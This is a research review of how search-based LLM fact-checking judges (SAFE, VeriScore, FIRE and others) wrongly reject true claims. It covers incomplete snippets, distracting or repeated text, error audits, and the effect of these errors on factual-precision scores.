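The snippets contained the detail for 136 facts, or 61%. Drug labels account for most of the failures, and without them the share would be 81%. The labels are long documents, and Walters and colleagues counted a clause as present only if a single snippet contained every group of its key terms. VeriScore's verdict rule is similar but less strict in one way, because it lets different snippets support different parts of a claim. A name or a revenue figure fits easily into 30 words, but a medical warning with several conditions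 often does not. A judge that searched once per claim and required explicit evidence would therefore do well on claims about deaths and badly on drug warnings, even if every claim were true.

Obscure subjects pose a different problem, because less has been written about them in the first place. For Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, GPT-5-mini wrote about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and following links from one subject to the next. Another model compared claims from a sample of these articles with the full Wikipedia article on the same subject. The subjects generally became more obscure as the number of links from Bush increased:

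| Links from the starting article | Supported | Wikipedia silent | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 84.6% | 14.4% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 72.6% | 26.0% | 1.4% |
| 6 | 56.0% | 43.0% | 1.0% |

These percentages cover only subjects that have a Wikipedia article, and about half of the subjects six links away had one. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not make more false claims about obscure subjects, and that the evidence simply doesn't cover what it gets right. The share of refuted claims stays low, but an article that omits a detail can't refute a false claim about it. Some of the 43% could be false claims that a longer article would have refuted. A snippet-based judge can draw on sites other than Wikipedia, but it reads much less of each page.

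### When a missing detail does not lead to rejection

Some results suggest that snippets are usually good enough. *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (2024) describes a fact-checking system that scored almost as well with only search snippets as with longer page text. The comparison probably understates the value of the longer text, because the system used the snippet whenever a website blocked it from downloading the page.

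In tests on sentences from long answers, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini accepted 94.5% of the supported sentences after reading ten snippets, and 93.3% after reading passages from five full pages instead. But with snippets, it also accepted 84% of the unsupported sentences. A judge this lenient will accept most true claims whether or not the snippets contain the key detail, so its high acceptance rate is weak evidence that missing details don't matter.

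Wang and colleagues then had the judge check each part of a sentence separately and search again for any part it could not settle. GPT-4o-mini now recognised 52% of the unsupported sentences, but its recall on the supported ones fell to 88.9%. GPT-5.1 in the same role recognised 71% of the unsupported sentences but only 75% of the supported ones, so it rejected more than twice the share of supported sentences that GPT-4o-mini did. A more capable model may therefore reject more true claims when the evidence is incomplete, if it is less willing to fill the gaps with assumptions.

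A lenient judge can accept false claims, because a missing detail can also make a false claim look true. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the snippets seemed to support a claim about mRNA vaccines that had spread on Arabic social media. The snippets had left out information about deaths after vaccination, which was in the full document and showed that the claim was false.

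## Does extra or irrelevant text push the judge towards the wrong label?

A search that returns nothing useful may make the verdict worse. Zhao and colleagues argue that surplus search results distract SAFE's judging model. They give this as one reason why BAFE, which searches at most once per claim, agreed with their annotators more often than SAFE did. They support the argument with the Gasalla and *City of God* cases but do not measure the effect separately.

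Extra text could mislead a judge if it contains a number or name similar to the one in the claim, or search-engine notes that the judge mistakes for evidence. The same uninformative result could also appear several times, and the judge could treat each copy as a separate sign that the claim is false.

Extra text doesn't change the label if the judge would have rejected the claim without it. Suppose no snippet mentions the footbridge's opening year. A judge that follows VeriScore's rule strictly will reject the claim about 1974 whether it reads two snippets or fifteen. Extra text can cause a false negative only if the snippets contain the key detail and the judge overlooks or disbelieves it, or if the judge would otherwise have accepted the claim from memory or by inference.

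### A similar number or name

In the *City of God* case, SAFE misread a figure of 50 nominations that belonged to something else. A second study by Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, contains a stranger example of this error. In one of the systems it tests, two models propose quotations for or against a claim, a third checks what each quotation shows, and ordinary code derives the verdict.

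The claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and all eight passages came from the files of other claims. One passage, which shared only the number 365 with the claim, traced a different statement to "a prank website called React 365". Both proposing models cited this as evidence against the claim, and the checking model, Qwen 3.5 9B, accepted it, so the system returned "refuted". The larger Qwen 3.5 27B, when used as the checker, rejected the quotation as irrelevant. Both models abstained when used as ordinary single judges on the same passages.

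This kind of coincidence can also make a judge accept a claim. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster version of VeriScore that searches once for each sentence of an answer and puts all the snippets into one list. The list averages about 186 snippets for 23 claims, so most of what the model reads while judging a claim is about something else. In a manual review of 401 claims, the researchers found high accuracy but some "false positives" caused by noisy evidence, which probably means unsupported claims that the model accepted. They also found that the label could flip when a search returned both supporting and contradicting passages.

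### Notes from the search engine

SAFE passes Google's notes on missing query words to its judging model along with the snippets. For the claim that Antonio Gasalla appeared in numerous plays, one note was "Missing: career plays". A model could take this to mean that he had no stage career, or that somebody had looked for his plays and found none.

The note is poor evidence for either conclusion because it is about the page's wording. A page about Gasalla's years in the theatre might not use the word "plays", and a page in Spanish almost certainly wouldn't. In the *City of God* results, the missing word was "count", which isn't in the claim.

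These notes could also cause the opposite error, since they place words from the query beside a snippet that lacked them. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) tests a similar effect on models that grade search results, and finds that adding query words to irrelevant passages or strings of random words can lead the models to label them relevant. Relevance is a weaker standard than support, so this is only an analogy.

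BAFE deletes the notes before its model reads the results. We can't tell how much this helps, because BAFE differs from SAFE in other ways. Deleting the notes is still a sensible precaution, because they contain little evidence about whether a claim is true.

### Silence counted several times

A search result that does not mention 1974 is weak evidence against the claim that the bridge opened then, because true claims are more likely than false ones to leave a trace on the web. How weak depends on how often a search would find nothing in each case:

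odds after the search = odds before × P(silence if true) / P(silence if false).

Suppose a claim has a 75% probability of being true, which is odds of 3 to 1. Suppose also that a search finds nothing about the claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false. One such search lowers the odds to 3 × 0.6/0.95 ≈ 1.9 to 1, or a probability of 65%.

If four more rounds return the same snippets, they add no evidence, and the judge's probability that the claim is true should stay at 65%. A judge that treats the five rounds as independent would multiply its starting odds by 0.6/0.95 five times, giving odds of about 0.30, or a probability of 23%.

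| Times the judge counts the same silence | Belief that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 3 | 43% |
| 4 | 32% |
| 5 | 23% |

If the judge accepts any claim to which it assigns a probability above 50%, it will switch from "supported" to "unsupported" at the third count. The 23% figure would be correct if the five rounds had searched different places independently, so the only mistake is treating copies as new evidence.

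Counting the same result repeatedly does less damage when the subject is obscure, because even true claims about it appear in few sources. If a search result fails to mention a true claim with probability 0.9 instead of 0.6, counting that result five times lowers the belief that the claim is true only from 75% to 70%.

This calculation illustrates how double counting works and is not a finding about language models. A model may do nothing like it when reading a list of snippets.

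### What happened when FIRE had to search

In 2024, Xie and colleagues tested how extra searches affect a judge's verdicts. The model in their system, FIRE, normally searches only when it is unsure. They made one version that had to search at least once before answering and another that had to search at least twice. They ran each version with GPT-4o-mini on 472 claims labelled true and 159 labelled false from Factcheck-Bench. In another version, they prompted the model to be less strict and more open-minded, without requiring it to search.

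| Version | Recall on true claims | Recall on false claims | Correct verdicts out of 631 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.84 | 0.74 | 514 |
| At least one search | 0.81 | 0.78 | 506 |
| At least two searches | 0.79 | 0.77 | 495 |
| "Less strict" prompt | 0.81 | 0.77 | 505 |

Compared with the default, the two-search version rejected about 24 more true claims and caught about five more false ones. Xie and colleagues suggest that the extra searches introduced noise.

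Noise should make a judge worse at telling true claims from false ones. Greater strictness makes it reject more claims of both kinds, so its recall falls on true claims and rises on false ones. The change from the default to one required search looks like greater strictness, since recall falls three points on true claims and rises four on false ones. With two required searches, both figures fall, as they would with noise, but the drop on false claims amounts to only one or two claims.

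The second requirement may not have worked as intended either. Xie and colleagues report that each search cost about $0.00105 and that searches for this version cost $0.87 in total, which works out to roughly 830 searches, or 1.3 per claim. Unless they recorded the costs in some other way, the model often answered without a second search.

Recall on true claims fell whether the model searched more or less than in the default version, which is a further reason for doubt. The "less strict" prompt had almost the same effect as one required search, although the model searched slightly less than in the default version. Six versions that stopped early when queries or results repeated also had lower recall on true claims (0.81 to 0.83) and higher recall on false ones (0.76 to 0.77). Xie and colleagues used this set to choose FIRE's settings, and the default may have done a little better on it by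 chance.

Verdicts can also change without any new text. Pavlíček and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which reordering the same passages changed whether the verdict was correct for ten of 100 claims, six in one direction and four in the other.

Even if the fall in recall is real, misleading text may not be the cause. By default, GPT-4o-mini can accept a familiar claim from memory. When it has to search and the snippets omit the key detail, it may reject a true claim it would otherwise have accepted, because it now relies on the snippets for confirmation. That would be the missing-detail failure described in the previous section, and a shorter evidence list with the same gap would cause it too.

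Xie and colleagues counted "partially supported" claims as true, so a judge that searches, finds the unsupported part and rejects such a claim is marked wrong, even though VeriScore's rule would require that rejection. The experiment therefore shows that forcing GPT-4o-mini to search did not improve its verdicts on these claims, but it can't show that irrelevant text misled the model.

### How much strictness alone can change

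Pavlíček and colleagues avoided this problem by giving different judges the same evidence. They took 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated and mixed each claim's real evidence with passages on related topics written for other claims. Of the 105 claims labelled "supported", Qwen 3.5 9B accepted 72 and Qwen 3.5 27B accepted 44. This 27-point difference is far larger than the five-point fall in FIRE's recall, and it arose without any additional searches.

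One claim said that two named men had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but did not name the men. The smaller model called the missing names a minor gap and accepted the claim. The larger model answered "not enough information", which was closer to the prompt's requirement that evidence support the whole claim but did not match the fact-checkers' label.

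When the larger model did reach a verdict, it was correct 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the smaller model. Pavlíček and colleagues had developed the prompt with the smaller model, so a different prompt might narrow the gap. Measuring the harm from extra text therefore requires keeping both the model and the prompt fixed.

### Irrelevant text beside the right evidence

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, tested the effect of irrelevant text more directly. They gave five open models the evidence needed to check a claim, surrounded by text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. They varied the total length from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens and placed the evidence at eleven positions from the beginning to the end.

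The table gives accuracy on FEVEROUS, a set with equal numbers of supported and refuted claims, so guessing would score about 0.50. The last column shows the lowest and highest accuracy across the four lengths when the evidence was in the middle.

| Model | Claim alone | Claim and evidence | Evidence in the middle of irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.46–0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.52–0.63 |
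| Qwen3-8B | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.71–0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.76–0.83 |

Irrelevant text could cancel the whole benefit of the evidence for the small models. Llama-3.1-8B did worse with evidence surrounded by irrelevant text than with no evidence. The two larger models lost much less accuracy, and at some lengths they lost none. Accuracy was generally higher when the evidence came near the beginning or end of the prompt. Bernardelle and colleagues report these results as overall accuracy, so we don't know whether the models rejected more true claims or accepted more false ones.

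The prompts in this experiment are also longer than what most snippet-based judges read. Fifteen snippets of 20 to 40 tokens each total 300 to 600 tokens, less than a third of the shortest prompt tested. A true claim is therefore unlikely to fail in SAFE simply because the evidence list is too long for a capable model. VeriFastScore's evidence lists, at about 4,000 tokens, are within the tested range.

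The topic of the irrelevant text also matters. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) gives a model a passage and a question the passage doesn't answer, then scores how distracting the passage is by the probability that the model answers anyway. Adding a passage that scored above 0.8 alongside the correct one lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. Passages that scored below 0.2 did much less harm. The tests used questions rather than claims, but the result suggests that a snippet about the film's other awards is more likely to mislead a judge than one about an unrelated subject.

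### Irrelevant text and no evidence

Judging is harder when the list contains related text but no evidence that settles the claim, which happens often. Pavlíček and colleagues created this situation by removing the real evidence for their 300 claims and leaving only passages written for other claims.

| Judge | "Supported" | "Refuted" | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 11 | 32 | 257 |
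| Qwen 3.5 27B | 7 | 14 | 279 |

Both models usually answered correctly that they could not decide. When they did decide, they labelled claims refuted two to three times as often as supported, although the set contained equal numbers of each. This is some evidence that related but irrelevant text pushes a judge towards rejection. But 27 of the smaller model's 43 decisions and 17 of the larger one's 21 matched the fact-checkers' labels, so some decisions may have relied on memory or on passages that happened to be relevant.

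With only two labels, the smaller model would reject 289 of the 300 claims, nearly all for lack of evidence. Text that turns "no decision" into "refuted" makes the explanation worse but doesn't change the score.

Other results conflict on how models behave when evidence is insufficient. Pavlíček and colleagues cite earlier work on question answering in which large models tended to give wrong answers instead of abstaining, but in their own test the larger model reached a verdict less often. In their separate study of retrieval, a judge reached a verdict on unsettled claims more often when it searched a larger collection. A model's size therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will treat a list of related but inconclusive snippets.

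### Repeated text

Experiments on repetition give mixed results, partly because they repeat text in different situations. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on 1,900 questions about invented events, so that the models could not answer from memory. The models read one document that supported the answer, several copies of it, or several different supporting documents.

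| Model | One document | Five copies | Five different documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53% | 53% | 77% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70% | 66% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 72% | 88% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 69% | 68% | 80% |

Five copies of the same document did almost no harm. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant only for Llama-3.2-3B, and Llama-3.2-1B gained slightly from two or three copies. The main drawback of repetition here was that it took the place of different documents, which raised accuracy by 11 to 24 points.

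Repetition has more influence when the text contradicts something else the model has read or believes. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models documents that opposed their initial answers to controversial yes-or-no questions. Different documents changed the answer in 63% to 68% of cases, depending on the model, while rewordings of a single document changed it in 70% to 77%. When the answer did change, it took fewer different documents than rewordings. The effect of repetition weakened when the model had already seen one document on each side.

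*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that repetition can also outweigh a source's credibility. The 13 open models tested read conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations, and preferred those attributed to governments or newspapers over those from individuals or social media. Repeating the less credible version could reverse this preference. Additional training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. VeriScore's prompt tells the model to consider whether a source is trustworthy, but several copies of a weak source might override that instruction.

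Splitting a judge's evidence into separate records can change how much weight it carries. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, presented the same 160 words from one document either as one record or as four records of 40 words. Splitting the text increased its influence on the models' choice between two answers by 10 to 33 percentage points, although the word order stayed the same. The increase remained when both versions had the same number of headings and the same total length. All four models had at most about eight billion parameters, so the effect may be weaker in the larger models that now serve as judges.

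This could make repeated search results more persuasive to some judges than to others. VeriScore lists each result separately, while FIRE receives the snippets from each search as a single string.

These experiments repeat text that favours a particular answer, so they are closer to the *City of God* case, with its repeated line about 50 nominations, than to a search that keeps returning snippets that don't mention the bridge's opening year. None of them tests whether a model grows more confident that a claim is false after reading five copies of a snippet that neither supports nor contradicts it.

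## How can one tell whether the search or the judge caused an error?

A judge can label a true claim "unsupported" either because the search missed the key detail or because the judge overlooked it. Overall accuracy counts both errors the same way, so one can't tell from accuracy alone whether the search or the judge needs repair.

Suppose that the evidence list contains the key detail for a share s of the true claims, and that the judge accepts a share a of these. It also accepts a share b of the other true claims, from memory or by inference. Then

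recall on true claims = sa + (1 − s)b.

These three invented judges have the same recall for different reasons:

| Judge | s | a | b | Recall | Recall with a perfect search (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

A perfect search would raise recall by 18 points for judges A and C but by only 8 for judge B. Judge C has by far the worst search, but its recall doesn't reflect this because it accepts more than half of the true claims it has no evidence for. One can tell the three judges apart only by looking at what each one read.

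### Following the evidence to the verdict

Pavlíček and colleagues did this in their November 2026 study of retrieval, using 293 claims from three public datasets. FEVER (100 claims) and FEVER 2.0 (93) contain statements to check against Wikipedia, and those in FEVER 2.0 are deliberately difficult. AVeriTeC (100) contains real-world claims to check against the web. For most claims, annotators had recorded the sentences or answers that settle them, so the researchers could look for this reference evidence in the collection, among the search results, and in the evidence list of up to eight passages that the judge read.

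The judge, Qwen 3.5 9B, could answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and could also report conflicting evidence. Ordinary code then applied several validation rules and changed the verdict to "not enough information" if the rest of the judge's reply did not support it.

The system checked each claim twice. It first searched small collections that held only annotated evidence: about 50 passages for each Wikipedia dataset and, for each AVeriTeC claim, the annotators' answers. It then searched all of Wikipedia (20.8 million passages) or the archived web pages for the claim (55 million passages across the 100 AVeriTeC claims). The system was almost guaranteed to find the evidence in the small collections, so errors there had to come mostly from later stages.

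### Errors with the evidence in hand

In the small collections, a single search gave the judge the complete reference evidence for 226 of the 228 claims with such evidence. The system still got 62 of the 228 claims wrong, and for 56 of those the judge had everything the annotators considered necessary.

In many of these errors, the system answered "not enough information" for claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted. This happened for 34 claims, and the judge had complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the judge itself gave that answer. In the other 18, it gave a different verdict and the validation rules overturned it.

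One of the 18 was the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found the sentence that refutes it, and the judge concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but entered "supported" in the verdict field. The code found no supporting passage and changed the answer to "not enough information". Retrieval and accuracy scores would show that the search succeeded and the final answer was wrong, but not that the judge had contradicted itself.

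The most damaging rule searched for words such as "said" or "declared" and, when it found one, had the model check whether the passages established who had said what. It mistook the noun "states" for such a verb in the claim "35% of revenue goes to states". The rule withheld ten verdicts, seven of which had been correct. On AVeriTeC, the validation rules together reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65.

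The 15 refusals by the judge itself seem to reflect a high standard of proof. For example, it would not rule out that a film was horror when the film was described as science fiction, or divide two stated numbers to check a percentage. Pavlíček and colleagues used the AI model Claude to sort these cases by reason, and no person independently checked the sorting.

If the judge had only two labels, 26 of the 33 failures would count as correct "unsupported" verdicts, because the annotators had marked those claims as refuted. The other seven claims were true. The judge declined to decide on three of them and wrongly answered "refuted" or "conflicting evidence" on two. It correctly accepted the remaining two because two passages together supported each claim, but the code overturned both verdicts because neither passage was enough alone. VeriScore's rule would allow such verdicts, since it lets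 different results support different parts of a claim.

### Ten judges with the same evidence

To see whether the problem was specific to one model, Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten judges from eight model families the same evidence lists for all 293 claims. The judges withheld a verdict on between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The 9B model withheld the fewest verdicts, 17, while the 27B and 122B models from the same family withheld 37 and 28.

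Across all ten judges there were 476 such outcomes. The validation rules caused 85, and the judges themselves declined in the other 391. The judges tended to decline on the same claims. At least seven of the ten withheld a verdict on 26 claims, while none did so on 76.

These results show how much judges can differ when the search is identical, but not that the cautious judges were wrong. The researchers did not check whether these lists contained the reference evidence, so some may have lacked the key detail.

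### What the full collections changed

With the full collections, accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. On the two Wikipedia datasets, almost none of the loss occurred because the search missed evidence it had found before.

| Wikipedia claims | Small collections | Full Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Complete evidence reached the judge | 127 of 128 | 109 of 128 |
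| Correct on claims marked supported or refuted | 101 of 128 | 101 of 128 |
| Correct on claims marked "not enough information" | 49 of 65 | 14 of 65 |

With full Wikipedia, the search found complete evidence for 18 fewer claims than with the small collections, but the number of correct verdicts on claims with evidence stayed the same. The drop in correct verdicts came from the 65 claims that should have remained undecided. In the small collections, 39 of these claims had no passage on their subject. Full Wikipedia supplied related pages, and the judge then reached a verdict. It made 51 errors on these claims, of which 48 were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted" and three were technical failures.

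More related text therefore made this judge too decisive, the opposite of the strictness that would explain false negatives. Nobody checked whether the extra verdicts had some basis in the passages, so a few may be due to gaps in the annotation. In a two-label score, only an unjustified "supported" would matter, because it would raise the answer's factual precision.

On AVeriTeC, missing evidence was a more plausible cause. For errors on claims with reference evidence in all three datasets, the table shows the first stage at which that evidence was missing.

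| What happened | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| Found, but left out of the evidence list | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Complete evidence, wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

All 37 errors in the first row are AVeriTeC claims for which the archive lacked at least one page that the annotators had cited. But a missing page doesn't prove that the search caused the error, because the system was still right about 23 of the 60 such claims. Other pages presumably sometimes contained the same information. Where the archive had every cited page, correct verdicts fell from 26 to 13 out of 39, and all the cited pages reached the judge for only six of those claims.

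The comparison on AVeriTeC also changes the form of the evidence, from annotators' concise answers to raw page text. Most of the loss was on refuted claims, where correct verdicts fell from 42 to 20 out of 66. On true claims, they fell only from 17 to 14 out of 21.

### Whether more searching recovered the loss

Pavlíček and colleagues also tested procedures that could search again. An adaptive gate prompted the model to judge whether the evidence was sufficient and, if not, to state what was missing. A question ledger generated up to three questions about the claim and searched for each. A tool agent chose its own searches and decided which passages to pass on. The table gives each procedure's accuracy on the full collections.

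| Procedure | Model calls per claim | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | about 1 | 62% | 57% | 36% |
| One search, run again | about 1 | 66% | 52% | 38% |
| Adaptive gate | 2.3–2.7 | 65% | 56% | 34% |
| Question ledger | about 4.6 | 63% | 57% | 37% |
| Tool agent | 7.7–10.9 | 66% | 52% | 42% |

Rerunning the one-search version changed its accuracy by two to five points, about as much as switching to any of the other procedures. The question ledger gave the judge different evidence for about four claims in five, but it corrected 18 verdicts and made 16 correct ones wrong. The tool agent found complete evidence for 107 claims but passed it on for only 89, while one search supplied it for 115.

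A later run kept a single copy of the model loaded throughout, which made the verdicts more stable. In that run, the gate corrected seven verdicts and made one correct verdict wrong, a gain of one to four points. On 714 previously unused Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 1.5 points lower than a single search, with a 95% interval for the difference from −5.2 to +2.1. Extra searching could still help slightly, but none of these procedures recovered more than a few of the 17 to 29 points lost.

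The study is a limited guide to snippet-based judges. None of its tests used live web search, all the search procedures used the same 9B model, and the researchers had already used the 293 claims while developing the system. The Wikipedia passages were two sentences long, about the length of a snippet, but a search engine can cut a snippet off in the middle of the relevant sentence.

### Errors that people sorted by hand

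Other researchers have read individual errors and assigned each one a cause. Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to this question with *Peerify*, a system that checks statements about a research paper against passages from that paper. They took 500 statements from the papers themselves, so the correct label was always "supported", and then examined 150 errors, 30 from each of five models.

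In 83 cases, the search found the right passage, but the judge did not label the claim supported because the passage lacked a small detail from the claim, such as an exact count. In another 54, the search missed the supporting passage. The remaining 13 were malformed replies that the program could not read as a label. Searching one paper is easier than searching the web, so missed evidence probably causes a larger share of false negatives in a judge that uses Google.

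In 2024, Xie and colleagues sorted 135 errors by FIRE, which included both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims:

| Cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| Problem with the dataset | 44 |
| Insufficient or inaccurate evidence from outside the model | 30 |
| Incorrect reasoning | 18 |
| Incorrect knowledge from training | 16 |
| Debatable claim | 15 |
| Overly strict reading | 8 |
| Need for expert scientific knowledge | 4 |

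The 30 evidence errors include cases in which the model reasoned wrongly without any outside evidence, so not all of them were failed searches. Of the 44 dataset problems, 13 were not claims (one was just the name Elvis Presley), 20 were unclear or subjective, and 11 probably had the wrong reference label. Evidence errors make up 30 of the 76 errors (39%) that remain after excluding dataset problems and debatable claims.

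*SAGE* (2025) reports similar results for a system that searches the web to grade answers to questions. It examines 100 cases in which the system disagreed with most of the human graders. In 23% of them, the system misunderstood the question and so searched poorly, and in another 15% the evidence was incomplete. In 32%, the judge reasoned badly from accurate evidence. Most of the other cases involved conflicting sources or invented justifications.

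These studies disagree on the main cause, partly because they divide errors between search and judge differently. Xie and colleagues describe a judge that rejected a claim about "FUN Word-Cross Puzzle" because the evidence referred to "Word-Cross Puzzle", which they call overly strict. An auditor who required the evidence to confirm every word would instead blame the search for missing a detail. The exact counts in the *Peerify* errors could also be classified either way. Before sorting errors, auditors therefore need a written rule for which inferences a judge may make.

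Rajendhran and colleagues reviewed 401 VeriFastScore verdicts by the strict standard, checking each against the snippets the model had received. An estimated 8.5% of the verdicts, or about 34, were wrong. In 76% of these errors, the model accepted a claim without enough support. That leaves only about eight claims that it rejected despite having the evidence.

VeriScore labels 41% of claims unsupported in the larger test set these claims came from. If VeriFastScore rejected the same share of the 401 claims, it would have rejected about 160, and misreading would explain roughly 5% of those rejections. Most of its false negatives would then come from snippets that lacked the key detail. This is a rough estimate from one person's review of 21 answers, but it is consistent with a judge that reads short extracts and must confirm every detail.

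Reference labels need checking as well. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), models flag suspicious cases in fact-checking datasets and people review them. The reviewers classed 159 cases as ambiguous and only 68 as errors by the model that had checked the claim. Without such a review, a researcher might count all these cases as failures of the search or the judge.

### An audit of rejected claims

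Anyone who can run a judge and save its searches can find out why it rejects true claims:

1. Draw a random sample of rejected claims and have people check them against full pages. Keep the true ones, and count separately those that nobody can settle.
2. Save every query and result, the exact text the judge read, and its complete reply. If code changes the verdict afterwards, save both versions.
3. Count the distinct evidence for each claim.
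4. Mark whether the snippets contain the key detail. If they don't, check whether any of the retrieved pages does.
5. Run the judge again on the same evidence list, then on that list with the right passage added, and finally on the passage alone.

For results from Google, *VistaHop* (2026) records the search provider, query, rank, address, title, snippet and time of retrieval, which is enough to reconstruct what the judge could have read. The fourth step also shows whether the snippet left out a detail that a retrieved page contains, or whether no retrieved page contains it and the search needed different pages.

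A model can help mark the key detail in a large sample. *Sufficient Context* (2024) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on 115 labelled cases and found it accurate at deciding whether retrieved text was sufficient to answer a question. People should still check some of the model's decisions. If the same model serves as both judge and marker, it may overlook the same detail in both roles, which would lead auditors to wrongly blame the search.

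The fifth step tests the diagnosis:

| Key detail in the original snippets? | List with the right passage added | Right passage alone | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | accepted | accepted | the search or the snippet left out the detail |
| No | rejected | accepted | the detail was missing, and other text also misled the judge |
| Yes | rejected | accepted | other text misled the judge |
| Yes | accepted | accepted | the judge overlooked the detail, or its position or wording mattered |
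| Yes or no | rejected | rejected | the judge misread the passage or applied too strict a standard |

The added passage should be copied directly from the page, with enough context to identify the subject. "It opened in the spring of 1974" would not be enough, because it doesn't name the footbridge. A summary written by the auditor could make the judge's task too easy. In the small AVeriTeC collections, for example, some of the annotators' answers stated the fact-checker's conclusion.

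Another useful check is to give the judge the same passage with a false version of the claim, such as one that puts the opening in 1947. If the judge accepts both versions, it hasn't used the year in the passage, so its acceptance of the true one does little to show that missing evidence caused the original error.

Some verdicts will change even if the evidence doesn't. Pavlíček and colleagues twice sent their judge identical input for all 293 claims in the small collections, with settings meant to make its replies repeatable. The verdict changed for 20 claims, and for 11 of these it changed between right and wrong. In a sample of only rejected true claims, every such change between the two labels looks like an improvement.

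The unchanged list in the fifth step measures this effect. Suppose the judge accepts 8 of 100 previously rejected claims when it rereads the same list, and 60 when it also has the right passage. The passage then accounts for about 52 acceptances, and the other 8 would probably have happened anyway.

*Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning, 2026) applied the same correction to a system that answered 400 questions, first with a smaller document collection and then with a larger one. Answers differed in meaning in 21.1% of comparisons between the two collections, but also in 10.9% of comparisons between two runs on the same collection, so changing the collection accounted for only about ten points. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, because many changes offset one another or replaced one wrong answer with another.

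### Live search changes between runs

If the audit repeats the searches instead of using saved results, the evidence may change. *FactSearch* (Fang and Mackenzie, 2026) states that the results of commercial search services can vary with time, location and software version, which makes it hard to separate errors in reasoning from changes in the search.

In Fang and Mackenzie's own evaluation, their system judged 91% of claims correctly, compared with 84% for FacTool, a 2023 system that searches Google. Both used GPT-4, but Fang and Mackenzie took FacTool's figure from its original paper. The web had changed since then, and the two systems used different search engines, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from better searching. Fang and Mackenzie run their own search software, so they control its settings, but it still collects results from public search engines that change.

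In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a score can change when the evidence is live. They saved the work of AI agents on 77 everyday tasks, such as comparing products and planning trips, and had a judge check it against the current versions of the cited pages. The average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and to 61.4% after 30, although the work had not changed. Such tasks often depend on prices and availability, which change often, so the effect should be much smaller for claims about birth dates or old films.

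A search service can change which snippets it returns, or how it ranks them, even when the facts stay the same. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) therefore recommends running all the systems in a comparison within a short period and publishing the raw search results. With those results, another researcher can test a new judging prompt on the same snippets months later.

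## What do wrongly rejected claims do to scores and to training?

People use a judge's verdicts to measure a model's factual precision or to train a model to raise it, and they rarely look at the verdicts individually. The judge's errors affect both the measurement and the training.

### From verdicts to a score

Let p be the true share of correct claims in a model's answers. Let s now stand for the judge's recall on true claims, and t for its recall on false ones, meaning the share of false claims that it rejects. The judge rightly accepts a share ps of all claims and wrongly accepts a share (1 − p)(1 − t). The precision it reports is therefore

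m = ps + (1 − p)(1 − t).

Xie and colleagues' forced-search experiment with FIRE supplies realistic values, with p = 0.748 for its claims. The default judge (s = 0.84, t = 0.74) would give a precision of 69.4%. The version that had to search at least twice (s = 0.79, t = 0.77) would give 64.9%. Changing the judge's settings thus lowers the score by 4.5 points, although the claims are the same.

The next table keeps the default judge and varies the accuracy of the model. The middle columns are in percentage points.

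| True share of correct claims | Lost to false negatives | Gained from false positives | Reported precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.0 | 13.0 | 55.0% |
| 74.8% | 12.0 | 6.6 | 69.4% |
| 95% | 15.2 | 1.3 | 81.1% |
| 100% | 16.0 | 0 | 84.0% |

Wrongly rejected true claims and wrongly accepted false claims cancel out when about 62% of a model's claims are true. The judge overstates the model's accuracy below that point and understates it above. The more accurate a model is, the more its score depends on wrong rejections. When a model is right 95% of the time, four out of five rejected claims are true. A model that made no mistakes would score 84%, because the judge accepts only 84% of true claims.

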